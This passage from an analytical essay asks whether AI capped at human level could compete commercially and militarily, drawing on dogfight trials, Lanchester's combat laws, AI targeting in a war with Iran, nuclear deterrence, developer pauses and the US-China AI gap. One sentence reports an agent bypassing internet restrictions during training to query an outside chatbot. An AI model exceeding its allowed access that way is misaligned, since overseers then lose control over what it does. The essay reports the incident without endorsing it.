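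Beyond programming, the best-known figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Its report *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) draws on 1,719 survey responses from 97 countries, collected in May and June 2026. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit was almost the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). These are respondents' own impressions, and savings from AI may not raise a firm's profit if it passes them on to customers or spends them keeping up with competitors. Still, the results suggest that better tools have not yet given most of the companies that buy them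 a large advantage.

### Do buyers pay for predictability?

Some customers may prefer a more predictable system even if it is less capable. Taboga names financial institutions, healthcare providers, legal services and public administrations, which need records of how a supplier handles data, a way to audit the system, and someone they can hold liable when it fails. Greater capability doesn't provide any of these. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and make unexpected decisions for the user.

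Customers pay more for closed models, which is some evidence that they value assurance, since suppliers of closed models can offer contracts, support and compensation. But the higher price also reflects convenience and the trouble of switching, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Most of the money also goes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable models, so their customers are paying for an accountable supplier without having to give up any capability.

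Usage data show little sign that cautious professions pay a premium for AI. *State of AI* places health and finance among the more expensive uses and suggests that customers there pay for accuracy, but accuracy may well require a more capable model. Legal work on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, about the same as translation, while search engine optimisation (getting a website to rank higher) cost $1.40.

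A real test would offer the same buyers a capped system that its developer understood and a more capable one that nobody understood. Conjecture's emulations would make that test possible if anyone built them. Until then, the law is a more plausible source of demand for capped systems than buyers' preferences. If a hospital could lawfully use only systems whose decisions an auditor can trace, it could not buy a more capable but opaque one.

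### What happens as the gap grows?

These studies all compare models that were for sale at about the same time, so the quality gaps are small. Under a fixed cap, the gap would keep widening. The closest thing to evidence about that is how fast prices have fallen for older levels of ability. GPT-4 led the field in 2023, and two years later the cheapest model that matched it cost about a thousandth as much as GPT-4 had. A developer that had stopped at that level would have had to cut its own costs nearly as fast to stay in business.

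Customers also moved to more capable models. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 30 on the Intelligence Index in January 2025 and from one scoring 44 by the end of the year. If a rival gained 14 points a year over a capped model, the price pattern that Demirer and colleagues found would imply a discount on the capped model of about 42 per cent after one year and 81 per cent after three. This extrapolates far from the data. A point on the index may not be worth the same at every level, and customers may stop paying for ability they cannot use.

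It could also understate the problem. A discount can keep customers only when both models can do the job. If an uncapped system designed a drug that no capped system could find, patients would not accept a cheaper drug that failed to treat them, so the capped developer could not compete on price.

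## Would a military limited to human-level AI lose to one that is not?

An army can't make up for weaker AI by cutting its prices, as a firm can. How much a cap would weaken a military depends on the task. Ability beyond the human level is an advantage in close-range air combat and hacking. But armies have so far used AI mostly for tasks such as sorting satellite images and listing targets, where the advantage comes from doing ordinary analysis very fast, and a capped system could do that too.

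No military limited to human-level AI has fought a war against one without that limit. The evidence comes from simulated and real test flights, the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and mathematical models of battle.

### Air combat

In August 2020, the American defence research agency DARPA ended its AlphaDogfight trials with five simulated fights between an AI and an F-16 pilot. The AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, had already beaten programs from seven other companies. It won all five fights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Both sides flew simulated F-16s and could use only their guns. The pilot, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, survived longer in each round but never hit the AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats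 Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

Heron's AI adjusted its flight far faster than a person can observe, decide and act. It also did not follow the rules that pilots train under, such as never passing within 500 feet of another aircraft, and those rules had shaped Banger's habits. An AI trained to imitate Air Force pilots would have learned the same habits, so Heron's AI would probably have exploited those habits too.

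Simulated dogfights, like Go, suit reinforcement learning (RL). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes another entry, which used RL to switch between several specialised ways of flying, and claims that it outperformed human experts. But the simulator gave the programs an advantage. Heron's program always had exact data on the state of both aircraft, which never happens in real combat, as Aviation Today (2020) pointed out.

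DARPA and the US Air Force then tested AI in real aircraft. In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the AI's aircraft and never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials would not say how often the AI won, citing "national security" (Breaking Defense, 2024). The public therefore knows that an AI can safely fly a dogfight but not how large its advantage is outside a simulator.

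Dogfights are also rare. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) explains that better sensors and missiles have gradually made combat beyond visual range the main form of air combat. At that distance, pilots fire at aircraft they cannot see, so radar, missile range and the timing of each shot matter more than sharp turns.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI called Centaur in long-range air combat. It flew a Gripen E fighter against an older, crewed Gripen and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab executive, said afterwards that it is "not a given" that a pilot will beat an opponent with AI support (TWZ, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, 2025). Saab and Helsing published no score. Helsing said Centaur had needed more than 500,000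 simulated flight hours to match human performance, according to GovConExec. A cap at the level of good human pilots would permit such a system, but a ban on reinforcement learning would not.

Tests in 2026 went further but did not settle the question. In April the X-62A used an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 trainer in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was flying an ordinary F-16 with an added control kit and a pilot on board. The programme's manager said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of real war. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that by November Saab had flown its own AI agents in simulated long-range combat.

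Even a human-level AI pilot would help an air force greatly, because the developer can copy it into every aircraft and it never tires. The number of aircraft, rather than pilots, would then limit the air force. A rival with better AI would still win more of the fights between equal aircraft, so the capped side would need more aircraft to compensate.

### Numbers against quality

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many extra fighters make up for lower quality. Suppose side A has A drones and side B has B drones. Each of A's drones destroys a enemy drones per minute, and each of B's destroys b. If every drone can aim at any enemy and moves on to the next once it has destroyed one, the losses are

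A's losses per minute = b × B

B's losses per minute = a × A

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that a × A² − b × B² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A will have drones left when B has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its drones times the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law.

Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which only some of the fighters can take part at once. For example, soldiers in a narrow pass fight one against one while the rest wait. The law also covers firing blindly into an area, where the number of hits depends on how many enemies happen to be there. In both cases a × A − b × B stays constant, and a side's strength is its quality times its numbers.

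Suppose an uncapped air force has 50 drones, a capped one has 100, and each uncapped drone is four times as effective as a capped one. Under the square law, the uncapped side's strength is 4 × 50² = 10,000 and the capped side's is 1 × 100² = 10,000, so they are evenly matched. Under the linear law, the strengths are 4 × 50 = 200 and 1 × 100 = 100, so the uncapped side wins with 25 drones left. The capped side would need 200 drones for an even fight.

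| Rival's advantage in quality | Numbers needed under the square law | Numbers needed under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as many | 2 times as many |
| 4 times | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |
| 10 times | 3.2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 100 times | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |

The square law favours a capped side that can attack with all its drones at once. If its 100 drones instead arrive in two waves of 50, the uncapped side's 50 better drones destroy the first wave, losing about seven, then destroy the second and finish with about 35. An uncapped commander who could split the capped force this way would gain more than the table shows.

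Drone swarms could fall under either law. Cheap drones that share what they see and strike together come close to meeting the conditions of the square law. Drones that arrive one after another, or that have to pass through a single gap in the air defences, are closer to the linear law. TWZ reports that the United States plans to build hundreds and perhaps thousands of low-cost drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. These would add to its numbers even if their AI were no better than a human pilot.

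Lanchester's laws fit real battles poorly. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law could reproduce American losses on Iwo Jima day by day, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese and chose a and b to fit. When Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the laws to daily records from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, neither law fitted well or did consistently better than the other. The equations leave out retreats, ammunition shortages and terrain. The laws help show how much the disadvantage of lower quality depends on the kind of fighting, but they cannot predict who would win a particular war.

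### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 to help American analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images, sensor data and information about troops, and it presents commanders with targets and ways to strike them. The software company Palantir is its main contractor. At the start of the Iran war, officers could query it in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude.

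Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that 20 soldiers using Maven did work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a figure that many accounts of the Iran war repeat. The figure comes from exercises held before the Iran war, so it is weak evidence of what Maven achieved there. Still, the gain it describes is in speed and labour. A trained person can find a vehicle in a photograph, and a capped system that did this as well as a person but on thousands of photographs at once would keep most of the advantage.

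American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nearly nine months later, Iran, led by his son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the AI systems mainly serve to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

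Iran had no comparable AI, so the war shows little about a contest between capped and uncapped systems. But it does show that a large advantage in finding and striking targets may not decide a war when the weaker side can keep fighting. A more capable targeting AI would probably have produced more targets, but the Americans already had enough.

Better judgement might have prevented some mistakes. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* describes a preliminary Pentagon investigation, which found that an American cruise missile probably hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Sources told reporters that the military had used outdated coordinates. Public satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. A careful human analyst with those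 images could have noticed the error, and so could a human-level AI told to check. The failure is therefore weak evidence that uncapped AI is needed, though it is a strong argument against speed without checking.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that alone does not prove Maven was the cause. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. This gets harder as the machine becomes more capable than the analyst, so capping AI at human level might make supervision easier.

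### Cyber operations and high command

A cap is probably a greater disadvantage in hacking than anywhere else, and extra drones are little help to a military whose networks have failed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems, so both sides would expect to win. A capped military could partly protect itself by keeping vital systems off shared networks and training its units to fight without central data. Saab and Helsing switched off Centaur's command data in some test flights to see how well it coped.

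A superhuman commander is a more speculative threat. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) proposed extending the methods that had won at strategy games and simulated dogfights to military command. AlphaStar could practise under StarCraft's real rules, but a military AI has to learn in a simulator, which may be wrong about how a real enemy behaves. If the simulated enemy surrenders after 10,000 strikes, the AI will learn to make 10,000 strikes, even if a real enemy would not surrender.

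Barak and Edelman's doubts about superhuman strategists apply here too, since wars are long, unusual and full of chance. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suspects that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also note that an AI might be less prone than leaders to emotion and misperception. Nobody has tested either claim in a real crisis.

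### What does waiting for a human cost?

A military could cap its AI's ability without requiring a person to approve each attack, or require approval without a cap. In Lanchester's equations, a side's quality includes how often it fires. Suppose a drone can find and attack a target in 5 seconds, and an operator takes another 15 to approve the attack. The drone then attacks once every 20 seconds instead of every 5, so its quality falls to a quarter. To make up for this, its side needs twice as many drones under the square law and four times as many under the linear law. A 15-second delay would hardly matter to an air strike that takes hours to plan.

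In the Iran war, Maven helped cut the time between finding a target and striking it from as much as 72 hours to a few hours, and people still fired the weapons, according to NDTV's *Let AI Do It* (2026). Human approval evidently did not prevent a very fast campaign, but we cannot tell from the war how much faster the campaign would have been without it.

Approval can also become a formality. NDTV describes an American goal of "a thousand decisions", which means identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. One officer would have 3.6 seconds per object, and 20 officers who split the list would have 72 seconds per object. As the fighting speeds up, proper review becomes a greater disadvantage and officers are more tempted to skip it.

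In close air combat, waiting for approval of each shot would probably be fatal, because the AI's main advantage over Banger was its speed. Jamming can also cut a drone's radio link to its operator, and a drone that needs permission then cannot attack. This has given both armies in Ukraine a reason to develop drones that can complete an attack alone. Commanders might reduce these problems by approving an area and a period of time in advance and letting the machine decide each shot.

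At least one military has resisted giving up the option of fully automated strikes. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic partly because the company would not allow Claude to carry out such strikes, and that the Pentagon has considered Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements.

Even so, the American and Chinese governments have reportedly agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement this way on 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control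 AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is less definite than the two countries' November 2024 agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their written accounts of a meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

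As Bessent describes the understanding, an officer might satisfy it by approving the start of a campaign, even if machines chose every target afterwards. It also sets no limit on how capable the machines may be. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

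### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Some people claim that the first country to build very advanced AI could dominate all the others, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning before disputing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country with AGI could automate most work, and large groups of such systems could speed up science and economic growth, leading to better weapons. If the systems also improved AI itself, each generation might build the next faster, and a lead of a few months might grow into an enormous gap. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

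A country that capped its AI at the level of the best humans could still have AGI in this sense, along with most of the automated labour. It would give up any gains beyond that level, including any runaway improvement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a small lead need not be decisive. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 even if no level dominates the one just below it. They draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier technologies that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and a better drone designed by AI still has to be built in factories. Robotics has advanced slowly, so those factories may take years to build.

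They also doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. A government could steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth withstands the best-resourced state attackers. A rival might even sabotage the leader. If AI did start to improve itself rapidly, the leading country could lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

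Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. AI may help companies improve their security, and more efficient training methods might let a leader get further ahead. A capped country also wouldn't benefit if a rival lost control of its AI, because it would face that AI along with everyone else.

Their argument is much stronger for a country that is slightly behind than for one that has stopped advancing. If the cap stays fixed, the gap grows until it may resemble the one between levels 15 and 30. If a rival's weapons become twice as effective every year, then after four years the capped country needs four times as many weapons to match it under the square law and 16 times as many under the linear law. After ten years it needs 32 times as many even under the square law. It also can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's model without abandoning its cap. A cap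 that rises as safeguards improve, as OpenAI proposes, would keep the gap smaller.

### What nuclear weapons change

A country with nuclear weapons does not need to win a conventional war to avoid conquest. It only needs its opponent to believe that some of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. The average number that get through is

warheads × (1 − share destroyed first) × (1 − share intercepted)

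If a capped country has 200 warheads, and an uncapped opponent destroys 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack and intercepts half of the rest, an average of five get through. If the opponent destroys 99 per cent and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, the average falls to 0.2, and the chance that any warhead arrives is about one in five. The opponent would have to be almost perfect at both tasks on its first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal.

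The main dispute is whether advanced AI could do this. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues think humans may be unable to predict the answer, and compare us to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon's reply seems stronger for the near future, because the attacker would need large numbers of new sensors and interceptors as well as better planning.

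Nuclear deterrence therefore weakens both conclusions. Even a large lead might not be decisive, because a capped country with a secure nuclear arsenal could lose in the air and in cyberspace without being at its rival's mercy. The number of drones would not decide the outcome either, because a breakthrough in finding submarines could remove the arsenal's protection without changing the balance of other weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would lack this protection. Deterrence also does little against smaller harms, such as hacking or a limited war over distant territory, because a threat to use nuclear weapons over them is hard to believe.

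Fear of losing the deterrent could be dangerous even if mistaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might make governments quick to launch in a crisis. A country falling behind might also hand launch decisions to machines, so that an attack on its leaders could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, known as the "dead hand". A cap adopted for safety could therefore make a hasty or automated launch more likely, if it left a nuclear power afraid that people would have too little time to decide whether to launch.

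## What happens to a developer or country that caps itself alone?

No developer or country has yet capped its AI at human level while its rivals carried on. The closest evidence comes from companies that made conditional promises to stop, companies that delayed models to their own disadvantage, and estimates of how soon China would catch up if the United States slowed down.

### Promises that depend on rivals

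Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

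Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI can relax its rules only after a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic is excused from pausing whenever it has a close competitor. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, so Anthropic's condition would nearly always be met.

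In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American reports that Anthropic also required a credible way to show that the developers had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. The software developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches called it a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

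### What restraint has cost so far

Developers have nevertheless held back some models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. One partner, the maker of the Firefox browser, then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

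In September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. One of its agents had bypassed the internet restrictions on a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI later called the pause a real competitive disadvantage, though outsiders cannot easily measure its size.

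On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had moved pretraining of its next model, the stage of training that builds its basic abilities, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

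Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead but only about a fifth of a seven-month one. *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (Profile, 2026) adds that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

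Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The company had released two new models on 9 November, so customers had little reason to leave yet. Any commercial cost is more likely to appear in 2027, when the next model arrives late.

Google did not slow its releases. It launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

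### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

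During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. The time lost therefore depends on how much faster research would go with the new one:

time lost = wait × (1 − 1/r)

where r is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait costs about two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If it doubles the speed, the costs are seven days and 45. The rule is therefore cheap while each new model adds little, and becomes expensive when self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei wants a brake.

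The safety organisation METR studied Anthropic from the inside from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80 per cent of the speed-up. The speed-up is the combined effect of many models and tools, so r for a single new model is probably well below 2.

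A company that waited 90 days with each new model while its rivals did not would lose time with every generation. If each model doubled the speed of research and the company built two a year, it would fall about three months further behind each year. A waiting period that rivals ignore works more like a cap than a single delay.

### Can a lone developer bring others along?

Amodei thinks a company can get its rivals to copy good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

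In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, partly because the companies are protecting their intellectual property. It also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt good practices, and that it could promote those practices while in second place.

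Amodei agrees that the method works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but says it works better for the leader. This is a problem for a capped developer, because as its models fell behind, it would become less attractive to the recruits and customers whose choices put pressure on its rivals. Rivals would also give up much less by copying embedded evaluators than by copying a limit on ability, so OpenAI's promise is weak evidence that they would copy a cap.

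Others doubt that outsiders can know whether a company is holding back. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The blog does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

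The restraint would depend less on trust if it were required by law, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that a law would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei does not explain who would control the regulator. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a small developer approaching the frontier would pay for the same testing and evaluators as Anthropic with far less money.

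The concern is reasonable for testing, which has a fixed cost, but weaker for the waiting period. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never have to wait, and those just behind the leaders could use the time to catch up.

### How far behind is China?

Amodei rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that did not slow would pull ahead. The passage appears in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

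scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure a lead. One looks backward and asks how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The other looks forward and asks how long the follower will need to match the leader's present ability. Most published figures look backward, because the forward measure requires a forecast. For a country thinking of stopping, however, the forward measure matters more.

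The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, on an index that combines many tests. Other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

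These estimates rely mainly on tests of released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, instead estimates the American lead from computing power. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 months of this by training on the outputs of American models. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month gap that Epoch measured. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different data, but ChinaTalk notes that evidence on how much training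 on those outputs helps is scarce.

### Learning from the leader

The copying in that estimate is called distillation. A developer puts questions to one model and trains another on its answers, as CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, explains. This is a form of imitation learning, but the model being imitated may itself exceed human level, in which case the copy can too. A cap that allowed only imitation learning would therefore also have to forbid imitating uncapped models.

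DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, a method called distillation, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation.

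Not everyone accepts that distillation matters this much. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that governments should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models further. The Chinese developer Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. According to the blog Interconnected, China's large technology companies need distillation much less than its independent start-ups.

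Followers also learn in other ways. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A developer a few months behind can buy training data and practice tasks for much less than the leader paid, and can adopt methods the leader has already shown to work. According to a separate Epoch AI article, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

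ChinaTalk concludes that a leader that slows down also slows its followers. If copying gives Chinese developers six months of progress, and American companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap may hardly change. The American companies might lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

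Limiting computing power would shrink the lead more, but less than proportionally. If the 13-month lead comes from having 16 times the computing power, and every doubling is worth the same, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months. American developers could then halve the computing power they use for training and still have a compute-based lead of almost ten months.

These arguments apply much better to a country than to a company. Google and OpenAI do their own frontier research and are only a few months from Anthropic, so they would lose little if Anthropic slowed down, and most competitors would move ahead.

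Recent events support the claim that Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them and may lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that one source told Reuters the safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, Chinese developer Zhipu's next flagship model.

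An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses that access completely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that distillation limits act faster because they hamper the later refinement of models, while computing limits have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. The gap could widen to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

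Both restrictions arrived at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. They also show what happens when the leader denies access to its models and chips, not what happens when it stops improving. A leader that slowed down but left its models open to copying would still help its rivals catch up.

### A delay and a ceiling

A timeline shows how a delay differs from a permanent cap. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and China keeps making one month of progress each month. The table shows how far the United States is ahead of or behind China, in months of progress.

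| American choice | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay by six weeks, then continue | 5.5 ahead | 5.5 ahead | 5.5 ahead |
| Stop for a year, then continue | 1 ahead | 5 behind | 5 behind |
| Continue at half speed | 4 ahead | 1 ahead | 5 behind |
| Stop permanently | 1 ahead | 5 behind | 17 behind |

The six-week delay uses up part of the lead once, while the permanent stop uses it all up after seven months.

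The table is pessimistic because it assumes that China loses nothing when the American models stop improving. If copying can only bring China up to the American ceiling, China has to get past it on its own. On the Institute for Progress's figures, China's computing power alone would take it past the ceiling after about 13 months. After two years it would be 11 months ahead instead of 17. A slower leader does slow its followers, but under a fixed cap the delay is only about half a year.

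Tighter chip controls would extend the lead a little. Remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips supply another fifth, according to the institute's figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If the United States cut off both and China could not replace them, the lead would grow by about three months, based on doubling times. Anthropic thinks that strong controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even a two-year lead would run out if the cap never rose and China kept advancing.

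The forecast could be wrong in either direction. China might struggle to advance once it had nobody to follow, and thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. But a rival that used AI to speed up its own research could pass the ceiling sooner than expected from past trends.

A cap at human level would also be harsher than the permanent stop in the table, because the United States would have to give up the superhuman abilities its systems already have. Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so they would immediately lead in some fields.

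A large lead might make a temporary limit easier to accept. Anthropic argues that a close race pressures companies to release models too early and makes governments reluctant to regulate. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down.

A country could also tie its cap to its rival's progress. With a seven-month lead, it could pause for four months and then raise the cap at the rival's pace, keeping a three-month lead. This would give it time for safety work without letting the rival pass it, but the cap would rise past human level whenever the rival did.

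## What did limits on the quality of warships achieve between the wars?

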